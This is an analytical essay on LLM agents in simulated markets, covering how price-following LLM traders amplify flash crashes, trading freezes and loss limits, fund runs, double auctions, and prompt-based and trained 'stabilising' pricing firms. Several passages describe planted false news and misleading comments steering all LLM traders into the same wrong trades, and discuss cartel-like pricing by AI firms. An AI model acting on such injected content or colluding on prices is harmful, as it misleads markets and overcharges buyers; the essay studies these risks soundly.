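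The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is the usual example of automated selling making a crash worse. US share indices fell about 9 per cent, mostly within minutes, and soon recovered much of the loss. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Mother Jones (2010) quotes it as saying that one large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it would sell faster when others traded more. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was no single culprit, because buyers were already scarce when the program started.

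### Traders with an estimate of value

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. Noise traders bought and sold at random, while LLM traders saw recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. The researchers varied the LLM traders' share of the market from none to all, testing one model at a time with five seeds per setting.

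With each of the three models, the average gap between price and value fell steadily as LLMs made up more of the market. The models that traded more shares in response to a given gap kept prices closer to value. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, traded about 1.5 shares per dollar of gap and left an average gap of about $1.33 when it ran the whole market. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose firms all survived in The Crash when buyers compared three prices, traded about 1.15 shares per dollar and left an average gap of about $2.10.

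This was an easy test to pass. Noise traders ignore value, so in a market with only noise traders, nothing pulls the price up to $120. Almost any trader that used the estimate would bring the price closer. The price rule also divides total orders by the number of traders, so a large group can't move the price more than a small one that trades in the same way. This means value traders can't overshoot just because there are many of them.

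In later runs that added ordinary market commentary, volatility rose with the share of LLM traders, even though prices still followed value better than with noise traders alone. Some of that volatility is unavoidable if prices follow value, because the asset's value rises by $20 and then falls by $30.

### Why better models could be riskier

The warning in the paper's title is based on two other results. In the first experiment, seven models responded to 64 scenarios that varied in price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between price and value. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each response that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remaining parts matched across models. The match was closer in pairs of more capable models, and sharing a provider made no clear difference.

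This matters because independent errors cancel out in a large group but shared ones don't. If each trader's remaining part has variance *v*, and the average correlation between traders is *ρ*, the variance of the average over *N* traders is

(1 − *ρ*) × *v* / *N* + *ρ* × *v*

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated *v* at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which makes *ρ* about 0.48. Eight such traders would reduce the variance to about 0.011, compared with 0.0026 for eight independent ones.

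The remaining part includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts as well as error, and better models may agree because they read the scenario correctly. The result also rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, which is weaker evidence than 21 independent observations.

In the second experiment, every LLM trader received the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When LLM traders made up the whole market, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as it was with noise traders alone. The LLM traders still traded towards an estimate of value, but they had all accepted the same wrong estimate.

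Neither experiment shows that better models make a market less stable. The misleading comments pushed every trader in the same direction, whatever its ability, and the market runs covered only three models. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three, traded in the wrong direction most often, which fits the warning. But the misleading comments raised volatility less in its markets than in the others.

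### Traders that follow the price

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests LLM traders that receive no estimate of value. The researchers first asked three models what to do with 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil. Each request included the last five minutes of prices and whether the position was new or down 3 per cent. Without any news, the models behaved very differently.

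- GPT-5.6 Luna never traded.
- DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had dropped 6 per cent and its position was in loss.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash bought after falls in up to 67 per cent of cases when its position was new, but sold in up to 33 per cent when it was in loss.

Planted false news made all three models sell in most cases, and a few hundred traders that reacted this way were enough to crash the simulated market.

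Wang and Saxena used the models' answers to build that market. Its one asset is always worth $100 and trades for a simulated hour in one-second steps. Between 0 and 800 LLM traders start with 300 shares each and make a decision every four minutes, using probabilities measured from one of the models. Rule-based value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. Wang and Saxena ran each setting with the same 50 random seeds so they could compare the same shock with and without LLM traders.

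The market's rules also imply how far a steady sale should lower the price. If someone sells *s* shares a second, the price falls until the value traders buy *s* shares a second, which happens at *s*/80 dollars below $100. In one of the two shocks without an attacker, a program sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the other, modelled on 2010, a program sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second, so the price should fall by $9.17. The simulated falls were almost the same as these predictions.

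| Traders added to the market | Deepest fall, smaller shock | Deepest fall, 2010-sized shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Gemini | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 6.7% | 17.3% |

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5 per cent. The market could absorb the smaller shock on its own, but the same shock caused a crash in 32 per cent of runs with 200 DeepSeek traders and in 94 per cent with 300. It took 800 Gemini traders to reach a similar rate, 92 per cent.

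By the same arithmetic, a $5 fall takes sales of 400 shares a second. The program sells 200, so the traders would need to sell another 200. If 300 traders all sold within one four-minute cycle, they would add 375 a second, so a little over half of them would be enough, or fewer if their orders were bunched together.

The size of the fall depends heavily on how fast the value traders can buy. With half the original number of value traders, 400 DeepSeek traders turned the smaller shock into an 18 per cent fall, compared with only 2.2 per cent with twice the original number. The smaller shock also caused a larger fall, of 24.2 per cent, when the DeepSeek traders decided every minute instead of every four minutes, because they sold again before the value traders had caught up.

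These runs are better evidence of amplification than The Crash, because the asset's value never changes and paired runs differ only in the LLM traders. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek than for Gemini. Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each market state. When they resampled those answers, the share of runs that crashed ranged from 0 to 100 per cent with 800 Gemini traders and from 40 to 100 per cent with 300 DeepSeek traders.

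Changing the prompt can also end a model's calm behaviour. In another test, Wang and Saxena added a sentence to each trader's prompt assigning it one of five investor types. The Luna traders assigned to be momentum traders, who trade in the direction of recent price moves, sold as prices fell. With 400 Luna traders divided among the five types, the smaller shock caused a crash in every run, whereas it caused none with the original prompt.

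### Trading freezes and position limits

Wang and Saxena tested two automatic controls that act without waiting for the model. One freezes the LLM traders' new orders for ten minutes after the price falls by more than three times the standard deviation of one-minute price changes in a calm market. The other caps each trader at 300 shares and stops it from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position.

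| Control, with 400 DeepSeek traders | Smaller shock | 2010-sized shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Both | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Standard US exchange pause | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze removed everything the LLM traders had added to both falls, but not the original shock. The limits on holdings and losses removed nearly as much. The loss limit was probably responsible for most of this reduction, because a cap on holdings can't stop anyone from selling, and doubling the cap changed the falls by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

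The exchange pause, which US exchanges already use for large stocks, stops all trading for five minutes. In the simulation, it starts when the price has stayed 5 per cent above or below its recent average for 15 seconds. If the price falls over several minutes, the average falls too, so the pause can start late or not at all.

To help prevent a crash, a loss limit has to stop a trader but leave its shares unsold. When Wang and Saxena replaced this kind of limit with a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically at a 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each wave of automatic sales pushed more traders past the threshold.

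The freeze also causes false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek traders 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini traders 2.4 times. US and EU rules require similar limits or emergency stops for conventional automated trading, but none of the 15 published LLM trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model.

### A run on a fund

Investors can also do damage by all withdrawing their money at once. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, simulated a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Each one who withdraws gets $1, but the fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to pay it, at the expense of those who stay. If *W* investors withdraw, each of the others gets

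2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments. At *θ* = 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody leaves, $1 if 20 others leave and about $0.79 if all 29 others do. Below 0.5, leaving is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do.

The LLM investors all ran on DeepSeek R1, now an old model, and each decided only once. They behaved as predicted at both extremes. In the middle range, some left and some stayed despite having identical prompts, because they made different assumptions about one another. Simple programs that learned by trial and error agreed with one another much more, and all switched from leaving to staying at about 0.56.

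Anand and colleagues then gave each LLM investor its own slightly inaccurate reading of *θ*. The investors now all assumed that the others would leave below some cut-off, and their withdrawals closely matched the theory. So LLM investors can act alike even when their information differs slightly.

In another version, the fund could fail and pay nothing to those who stayed, though average returns were unchanged. The LLM investors barely changed their decisions, but the learning programs kept withdrawing until *θ* reached about 0.85. Each failure cut a program's score for staying by 10 per cent, and once the program switched to withdrawing, it rarely got the good results that would have raised the score again.

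The LLM investors could calculate the value of staying invested, and they didn't panic over a risk that left the average return unchanged. But they made only one decision and never saw a falling price, so the experiment can't show whether they would join a run that had already started.

### Holding out for one more cent

LLM traders can also fail to settle on a sensible price even when nothing has gone wrong. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with 11 LLM buyers and 11 LLM sellers in place of people. They trade in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both post offers, as on most stock exchanges. Each trader is given only its own price limit, between $0.75 and $3.25. Theory predicts six trades a round at $2.

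The researchers ran ten five-round markets with each model. In the table, dispersion is the typical distance of trade prices from $2, as a percentage of $2. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 11.8% | 3.5% | 6 | Not given |
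| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 3.5 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 4.1 | 72% |

The smallest model came closest to the human pattern, and the other two showed no steady improvement. Most traders improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. All 22 traders shared at most 300 turns per round, so closing a $1 gap between the best bid and the best asking price at that rate would take a third of the turns. GPT-5.4 usually waited until the gap had almost closed, and many profitable trades never happened.

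Longer rounds might have helped the LLM traders, and the human figures seem to come from a single session, since the trade counts are whole numbers. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that LLM traders will find a competitive price where people do. Struski and colleagues point out that high prices among LLM sellers are therefore weaker evidence of collusion, because sellers that aren't colluding may also fail to reach the competitive price.

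### Following value or following the price

Two studies of price bubbles also suggest that what traders follow matters. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), LLM agents forecast the price of an asset with a correct value of 60. Bubbles formed where many agents extrapolated recent price movements and few tied their forecasts to an estimate of value. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices rose above a value of 14 in the early rounds and later fell back. This happened whether all the traders used one model or different models competed.

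LLM traders calm a market when they trade towards a sound estimate of value, and amplify a fall when they sell because the price has dropped. Traders acting together correct the price faster if their shared estimate is right, but deepen the fall if it is wrong or they are only following the price. When Wang and Saxena gave 400 DeepSeek traders irregular decision times, the 2010-sized fall shrank from 17.3 to 13.3 per cent. Mixing the three models reduced it to 12.8 per cent, partly because a third of the traders then behaved like Luna and didn't sell.

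However, traders who know an asset's value don't always calm the market. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy after rises and sell after falls. The two main simulations, whose results contrast, also used different models in different markets. A direct test would be to tell Wang and Saxena's traders that the asset is worth about $100 and then repeat the same shocks.

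A firm's break-even price is the closest equivalent to an asset's value when the firm sets its own prices. A firm that bases its prices on its costs resembles a value trader, while one that charges 2 per cent less than yesterday's market average resembles a trader who follows the price. But most of the Gemini and GPT firms in The Crash failed even though they knew their unit cost.

One likely reason is that a goods market doesn't reward a firm for steadying the price. A trader who buys a $100 share at $91 profits when the price recovers, so a fall attracts buyers who help to reverse it. A firm that keeps charging $1.50 while its rivals charge $1.05 loses its customers. Damage in a goods market is also harder to undo. The simulated share price fell after the 2010-sized shock and recovered within minutes, but a bankrupt firm in Agent Bazaar never reopens.

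The danger of acting together applies more directly to AI-run firms, since those that run the same model may all cut their prices on the same day. Using different models or setting prices on different days might slow a price war, as similar differences softened the simulated crash, but the first firm to cut its price would still take customers from the others.

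## How does a stabilising firm work, and when does it fail?

A stabilising firm is an LLM firm with extra instructions to keep its price above cost whatever its rivals charge. Karten and colleagues put such firms into The Crash to test whether they would stop the price wars. Few firms failed when each buyer saw only one price, but most still failed when buyers saw all five. When buyers saw three prices, Gemini's firms survived only if every firm in the market had the instructions.

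### The instructions

The harness changes what the model reads before it sets a price and leaves the model itself alone. It gives the firm the role of "a price anchor in this market", along with three rules and a short review of its own past. The rules are:

- **Price floor.** The firm never sells below its unit cost plus overhead.
- **No following.** When rivals drop below the firm's target price, it keeps its own price where it is.
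- **Cautious buying.** The firm orders only as much stock as it expects to sell at its target price.

The review shows the firm its two best days so far, ranked by a score that combines its profit with the health of the whole market. In the published example, day 6 scores 1.438, and its entry gives the previous day's average market price ($2.52) and sales (44 items). The example must be an illustration, because it lists days 6 and 8 as past days in a report whose recent history starts on day 3.

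The review shows the firm some days from before the last three, but only selected ones. A firm that charged $2 on 40 days and sold nothing on 35 of them would see only two of the five days with sales, and might conclude that $2 works well.

The rules don't name a target price, so each firm picks its own. They also set no upper limit.

The price floor can vary, because a firm's break-even price depends on its sales. If a firm recalculates its floor from yesterday's sales, losing customers raises the lowest price it may charge, just when a lower price might win them back. For example, a firm with one customer a day would have a floor of $3.

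### One day's decision

Suppose a stabilising firm has charged $2 since the start, in a market where each buyer compares three prices. On the morning of day 21, it has $230 in cash and four items in stock. The day before, two rivals cut their prices to $1.54 and $1.56, while the other two charged $2.05. The firm's report shows only the market average, $1.84, and its own sales, which dropped to three. On its two best days, everybody charged about $2 and it sold nine items.

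At three sales a day, the floor is $1.67, so the firm can charge $2. The market average has fallen below the firm's target, but the firm keeps its price at $2 under the no-following rule. It expects about three customers and already has four items, so it orders nothing.

If its rivals don't change their prices, the firm makes $1 that day after overhead. If it had charged $1.50 and ordered enough stock, it would have been the cheapest, sold 18 items and made $7. Following the rules therefore costs it $6, which it can afford for a while. But if one of the firms at $2.05 drops its price to $1.99, the stabilising firm becomes the fourth cheapest and sells nothing.

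The cautious-buying rule is the most likely to help the firm itself, because ordering too much can ruin a firm sooner than having no customers.

### Results by number of stabilising firms

Karten and colleagues ran markets of five firms, of which zero, one, three or five were stabilising firms. They call this number *k*. The rest were ordinary firms run by the same model. Each bankruptcy rate again covers 15 firms, five in each of three runs.

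| Prices each buyer compares | Stabilising firms (*k*) | Bankruptcy rate | Firms that failed, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Gemini 0.20, GPT 0.13, Sonnet 0.13 | 3, 2 and 2 |
| 3 | 3 | Gemini and GPT above 0.80 | At least 13 for each |
| 3 | 5 | Gemini 0.07 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | All three models above 0.65 | At least 10 for each |

The low failure rates in the first row are weak evidence that the harness works. When a buyer sees only one price, firms can't take customers from each other by undercutting, so few should fail with or without the instructions. The seven firms that failed must have charged too little for a long time or ordered too much stock.

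In the second row, the harness clearly failed to protect either the firms that had it or the other firms in their markets. Each of the three markets had three stabilising firms and two ordinary ones, for a total of nine stabilising and six ordinary firms. If 13 of the 15 failed, they included at least seven stabilising firms and at least four ordinary ones.

The harness had its best result with Gemini at *k* = 5, where only one firm failed, compared with 13 when no firm had the harness. But *k* = 5 means that every firm has it, a condition that is hard to meet in a real market because no seller can choose its competitors' instructions. Even at *k* = 5, when buyers compared all five prices, at least ten of each model's 15 firms failed, so at least two of its three markets lost most of their sellers.

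In their summary, Karten and colleagues say the harness lowers bankruptcies for all the models. GPT's results at a discovery limit of 3 don't fit that claim, since ten of its firms failed with no stabilising firms and at least 13 failed with three. A difference of three firms could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the instructions hurt GPT's firms, but it doesn't support the claim that they helped either. The harness couldn't lower Sonnet's bankruptcies at that limit, because none of its firms failed without it.

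Karten and colleagues write that prices, sales and volatility all improved as they added stabilising firms, but the claim about volatility has a similar exception. The highest volatility in the study, Sonnet's 5.60 at a limit of 5, occurred with one stabilising firm, so adding the first one did not reduce volatility in that market.

### Why holding a price can ruin a firm

These firms most likely failed because a firm with a steady price has no customers while buyers can see enough cheaper rivals. This is an inference from the market's rules, since the published results don't show what each firm charged and sold before it failed.

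In a market where each buyer compares three prices, suppose three stabilising firms all charge $2 and two ordinary firms take turns being the cheapest at around $1.20. The ordinary firms get 27 of the 30 daily customers. The other three customers see only the stabilising firms, so each of those firms gets one customer a day. It makes $1 on that sale but owes $2 in overhead. These losses, together with the cash tax, bankrupt it on day 64. Each ordinary firm makes a profit of about 70 cents a day and just survives.

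The result reverses if the ordinary firms cut their price further, to $1.00. They then lose $2 a day each and fail on day 51, when each stabilising firm still has about $18. The three stabilising firms then share all 30 customers and make $8 a day each. Holding a price therefore works only if the undercutters run out of money first, which they do at $1.00 but not at $1.20.

The bet is worse if the stabilising firms charge different prices. If they charge $1.90, $2.00 and $2.10, only the $1.90 firm gets the three spare customers, and the other two fail on day 51. Every buyer then sees all three remaining firms, two of which charge $1.20, so the $1.90 firm loses its last customers and fails around day 67.

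### Five firms that all hold their prices

If all five firms have the harness, none deliberately undercuts the others, but firms can still fail. If they charge $1.80, $1.90, $2.00, $2.10 and $2.20 in a market where buyers see every price, the $1.80 firm gets all 30 customers. The other four sell nothing and fail on day 51, although no firm has cut its price or sold below cost.

The no-following rule, which is meant to prevent a downward price spiral, makes this hard to escape. The $1.90 firm could save itself by moving to $1.80 and splitting the customers, but its instructions are to keep its price because the cheapest firm is charging less than the target price.

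This explanation is incomplete, because it predicts too many failures for Gemini at a limit of 3. If five firms kept five different prices for a year, the two most expensive would fail first and others would follow, but only one of Gemini's 15 firms failed. Its firms must have matched one another's prices or changed places in the price ranking often enough to share the customers.

If the firms changed places in the price order from day to day, the cautious-buying rule could explain why the harness worked when buyers saw three prices but not when they saw five. Suppose the firms all charge about $2, each is equally likely to hold any place in the price order on a given day, and each starts the day with six items, its fair share of the market. Suppose also that a customer who finds a firm sold out leaves without buying.

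| | Buyers compare 3 prices | Buyers compare 5 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, from cheapest firm to dearest | 18, 9, 3, 0, 0 | 30, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Sales with six items in stock | 6, 6, 3, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average sales per firm per day | 3 | 1.2 |
| Break-even price | $1.67 | $2.67 |
| Daily result at $2, before tax | $1.00 profit | $0.80 loss |

The same five firms, with the same instructions, would all survive at a limit of 3 but fail at a limit of 5, much as Gemini's did. At a limit of 5, each firm is the cheapest one day in five, and on that day it runs out of stock after six sales and turns 24 customers away. With the cash tax, it fails on about day 68.

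That account depends on what customers do when a firm has sold out. If they moved on to the next cheapest firm, cautious buying would spread them evenly, and each of the five firms would sell six items a day. Karten and colleagues link falling sales to a shrinking supply as firms close, which suggests that stock can limit sales but doesn't show whether customers move on.

Testing this would require daily records of each firm's price, stock and sales, along with its closing date and whether it had the harness. If lost customers are the cause, the stabilising firms that failed should have had few or no sales in their last weeks, while charging more than the cheapest firm in the market, and those with higher prices should have failed earlier. If they were still selling plenty of goods when they ran out of money, the cause was their prices or their orders.

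### Did the firms follow their instructions?

The same records would show whether the stabilising firms held their prices. The harness is only text, and the simulation doesn't enforce it, so a model can read the rules and still charge 90 cents. If GPT's firms abandoned their prices when sales stopped, the experiment showed that GPT didn't keep to the strategy, but it didn't test whether the strategy works when firms follow it.

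Other experiments suggest that a prompt's wording changes an LLM firm's prices, but that the market's incentives can matter more. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-firm market of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model than GPT-4. The prompts shifted prices in the same direction as in the earlier study. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of the 21 runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent for the prompt that mentioned undercutting.

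Garra then tried three ways of bringing the high prices down. A written warning lowered them, but some stayed above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, deducting expected legal damages from the firms' profits brought prices close to that level. Adding an active competitor that priced at random had the strongest effect. With both prompts, it pushed prices below the competitive benchmark for such a market.

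The comparison is indirect because Garra was trying to lower prices, while the stabilising harness is meant to hold them up. The experiment also used only one model. Like the harness, though, the warning changed what the firms read and not what they earned. The random competitor's effect also fits the results at *k* = 3, where firms with price-holding instructions shared a market with sellers that had none.

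### Rivals that take advantage

The ordinary firms in The Crash were not designed to exploit a stabilising firm, and nobody has tested the harness against a rival that is. If buyers see every price and the lowest is a stabilising firm's fixed $2, a rival can charge $1.99, sell 30 items and make $27.70 a day after overhead, and the stabilising firm will not cut its price in response.

Bichler and colleagues saw something close to this in their market with identical goods, where the unit cost was 10 cents and buyers would pay up to 36. An LLM firm that had access to the full price history charged a high price. Its rival, a conventional learning program called coin betting, could calculate from that price what each of its own possible prices would have earned, and it settled one or two price steps lower. After about 200 rounds, the LLM firm gave up its high price, and both firms' prices dropped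 to around 19 cents. Over 300 rounds, the coin betting program earned 71 per cent of the profit.

Unlike a stabilising firm, that LLM firm was free to give up. In Agent Bazaar, a firm with no sales would also be bankrupt long before round 200.

The opposite happened when Bichler and colleagues paired the same kind of LLM firm with a simple rule that raises its price by one step after any sale and lowers it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the LLM firm matched the rule's price exactly. The two split the customers, so the rule made sales and raised its price, and the LLM firm raised its price too. Both reached the 36-cent ceiling in round 21 and stayed there. Each of these results comes from a single run, but together they suggest that whether a high-priced firm survives depends heavily on how its rival learns.

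### A price that varies instead

A firm can also ignore its rivals without being so easy to undercut. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a market with two sellers. One picks its price at random, using fixed odds, and never reacts to the other. The other uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does at least as well as if it had always charged the best single price. The paper proves that the first seller can choose its odds so that both earn a fixed share of what a monopolist would make, even though buyers always go to the cheaper seller.

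Suppose 30 customers a day see both prices and buy from the cheaper firm. Each unit costs $1, and the first firm charges $4 on half of the days and $2 on the other half, at random. A rival that charges $1.99 sells every day and makes $29.70 a day. At $3.99, it sells only on the $4 days but averages $44.85 a day, so a rival that learns from its profits will move up to $3.99. The first firm then gets all the customers on its $2 days and averages $15 a day. All these profits are before overhead.

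If the first firm had charged a constant $2, it would have earned nothing, because the rival would have stayed at $1.99. The unpredictable high prices give the rival a reason to charge more, and the low ones bring in customers.

This points to a different stabilising firm that stays above cost but varies its price from day to day. It might survive in markets where the published harness fails, although it would hardly make prices less volatile. The proof assumes two sellers and a rival that learns from experience over many rounds. The Crash has five firms and a short deadline, so neither condition holds, and no one has tried such a harness there.

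### Versions nobody has run

Karten and colleagues always used the harness's rules and its review of past days together, so Gemini's success at *k* = 5 could come from either or both. Testing each alone would separate their effects. The difference matters in practice because a shop owner can easily paste three rules into a prompt, while the review needs a record of the whole market's health.

Karten and colleagues also did not test *k* = 2 or *k* = 4. For Gemini at a limit of 3, the change from near-total failure to near-total survival comes between three and five stabilising firms. If four are enough, the market can tolerate one undercutter. If it takes all five, a single seller without the instructions can cause the rest to fail, and the harness is of little use unless someone can impose it on every seller.

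The open-source version from Swarms lets users set any number of stabilising firms, so anyone could run the missing cases. Its documentation describes the harness as a credible price floor that helps even ordinary competitors. That is hard to reconcile with Gemini's results at a limit of 3, where the bankruptcy rate stayed above 80 per cent with either one or three stabilising firms. A firm that keeps to a price floor doesn't prevent others from pricing below it. Swarms builds the harness as an alternative system prompt, and the documentation mentions no review of past days, so its version may come close to testing the rules alone.

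Another gap is how markets behave when different models run the firms. Firms run by Sonnet kept their prices up at a limit of 3 without any harness, so two of them might stabilise a market that also contained three Gemini firms, or they might lose their customers and fail.

### Is this a cartel by another route?

Five stabilising firms act much like a cartel, because they all keep their prices up and don't compete for customers. Their customers pay more as a result. In the stable markets, prices ended at 1.45 to 2.69 times unit cost, while five firms with equal shares need only 1.33 times unit cost to cover their overhead.

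Arunachaleswaran and colleagues quote the standard view in economics that high prices alone aren't collusion, which usually also requires a scheme of rewards and punishments to make each firm stick to the high price. A stabilising firm has instructions not to respond when a rival undercuts it, so it punishes nobody and is an unusually weak cartel member. In the vending-machine example, the threat of a deep price war made an agreement worth keeping, and the no-following rule removes that threat. This may be another reason why three stabilising firms couldn't keep a market stable.

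Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the standard view of collusion may be too narrow, because prices in their model end up near the monopoly level without any threats. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, disagrees that this is collusion. He argues that collusion needs at least two complicit parties, and that only the firm with the fixed odds is behaving non-competitively in that model. Its rival is making the most of the demand it faces. Hartline still thinks regulators should act against the firm with the fixed odds. They may be unable to tell a seller that prices naively from one that is manipulating the market, so they would have to act against both to keep prices competitive, which he admits may be difficult.

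On Hartline's test, one stabilising firm among four that compete normally is not colluding. It is harder to rule out collusion among five stabilising firms, because none is trying to find its best response to the others, and each owner could have chosen a harness that did. If the five owners picked the same instructions independently, there was no agreement, but if they picked them because they expected the others to do the same, the main difference from a cartel is the lack of a formal agreement.

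### What stability costs the buyer

Buyers fared worse without stabilising firms, which is the reply to the cartel objection. In markets without these firms, Gemini's final price averaged 3.42 times unit cost and GPT's averaged 3.69, because price wars had removed most of the competition. The table shows what 30 customers would pay in a day at each price.

| Market | Price | Total paid by 30 customers |
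|---|---|---|
| Five firms that just break even | $1.33 | $40.00 |
| Stable market, lowest price | $1.45 | $43.50 |
| Sonnet without any stabilising firms | $1.94 | $58.20 |
| Stable market, highest price | $2.69 | $80.70 |
| After the crash, Gemini | $3.42 | $102.60 |
| After the crash, GPT | $3.69 | $110.70 |

Final prices leave out the low prices that buyers get during a price war. Suppose the price is $1.20 for 68 days and a lone survivor then charges $3.42 for the rest of the year. The average over the year is $3.01, which is more than the highest price in the stable markets. The cheap period would have to last 120 days for buyers to pay less on average than a steady $2.69, and 324 days for them to pay less than a steady $1.45. With the cash tax, five firms sharing the customers at $1.20 run out of money long before day 120.

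The reply is weaker in a market that new sellers can enter. A survivor charging $3.42 would attract competitors, so high prices would not last long, and buyers might do best with repeated price wars and a steady supply of new firms willing to lose money. Agent Bazaar has no new sellers, so it shows the crash at its most harmful to buyers.

The harness also seems to have helped buyers in some markets where it did not keep sellers from going bankrupt. With three stabilising firms at a limit of 3, Gemini's bankruptcy rate stayed above 80 per cent, but Karten and colleagues report that the high prices at the end became less extreme. The last surviving firm may often have been a stabilising one that kept its old price, as instructed, when it could have charged more.

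At $1.45, buyers pay about 9 per cent more than five firms need to break even, which seems a reasonable premium for keeping a choice of sellers. At $2.69, they pay about twice what the firms need, and the case for the harness depends on the comparison with a monopolist. Firms can avoid bankruptcy at a lower price. If five firms had equal shares and all charged $1.50, each would make $1 a day after overhead. A fourth rule that set a maximum price could therefore remove most of the overcharge, though it would not help a stabilising firm that had already lost its customers.

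## Does training work better than instructions?

Training made a small model much better at keeping its simulated markets open, but nobody has shown that it works in the markets where price-holding instructions failed. Karten and colleagues tried training because their stabilising firms kept going bankrupt when buyers compared many prices. They trained Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's answers), by running it through hundreds of short markets and reinforcing the behaviour that led to good results.

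### How the model learned

The method, REINFORCE++, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Training ran for 27 iterations of 32 episodes each. Each episode simulated 32 days in a new market with five firms. In total, training covered 864 markets and about 76 simulated years of trading, and took about 24 hours of computing.

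Before this, the model learned to imitate 500 synthetic examples of a prompt and its answer. Karten and colleagues then trained only a small add-on of about 116 million parameters, 1.3 per cent of the model's size. They also had the model reply with just a price and a stock order, without writing out its reasoning, whereas the firms in The Crash reasoned first.

The trained model's opponents ran on a copy of the original model, compressed to save memory. This copy was not updated during training, so the trained model faced the same kind of opponent throughout.

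After each batch of markets, training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −average of [*A* × log *π*(*a*)] + 0.2 × (log *π*(*a*) − log *π*₀(*a*))²

Here *a* is a token the model produced, *π*(*a*) is the probability the model now gives it, and *π*₀(*a*) is the probability the original model gave it. The advantage, *A*, measures how much better than usual the episode turned out. The loss falls if the token becomes more likely when *A* is positive, or less likely when *A* is negative.

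The second term penalises the model for drifting away from the original, which keeps training from damaging its other abilities.

| Probability now | Log ratio | Penalty without squaring | Penalty with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.69 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Without squaring, the penalty in the first row is negative, so it rewards making that token rarer, whatever happened in the market. Larger penalties on other tokens should cancel out these rewards on average, but training applies the penalty one token at a time. Karten and colleagues found that the negative penalties rewarded drift until the model collapsed. With squaring, halving a token's probability carries the same penalty as doubling it.

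Karten and colleagues are less clear about what counted as a good result. The rules of The Crash label a firm's daily profit as its reward, but the researchers also say they trained on episodes scored by their Economic Alignment Score, which covers the whole market. A firm rewarded only for its own profit would have good reason to undercut its partners by a cent.

### Taking the partners away

Training started with easy markets, in which all five firms were stabilising firms. Ordinary firms entered only as the share of surviving firms rose.

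| Survival rate | Stabilising firms in the training markets |
|---|---|
| Below 60% | Five |
| Above 60% | Five in 60% of markets, four in 40% |
| Above 75% | Five in 40%, four in 30%, three in 30% |
| Above 85% | A mix that also includes two and one |

This arrangement, in which the difficulty adjusts to the learner's progress, is called an adaptive curriculum. The model moved back and forth between stages and had reached the third by iteration 15. Karten and colleagues take this as proof that it can keep a market stable "even when outnumbered by competitive firms". But three firms out of five are a majority, and markets at the third stage had 4.1 stabilising firms on average. Ordinary firms outnumber stabilising ones only in some markets in the last stage, and the study doesn't report results for those markets separately.

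The description also leaves open whether the trained model ran all the stabilising firms in a market or only one, with the frozen copy running the others. If it ran them all, it learned mostly by trading with itself.

### The results

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stability score, five stabilising firms | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Stability score, mixed curriculum | 0.39 | 0.62 |
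| Firms that survived | 21% | 87% |
| Ordinary firms that survived | 0% | 68% |

The price also settled near $2.00, twice the unit cost, and moved little from day to day.

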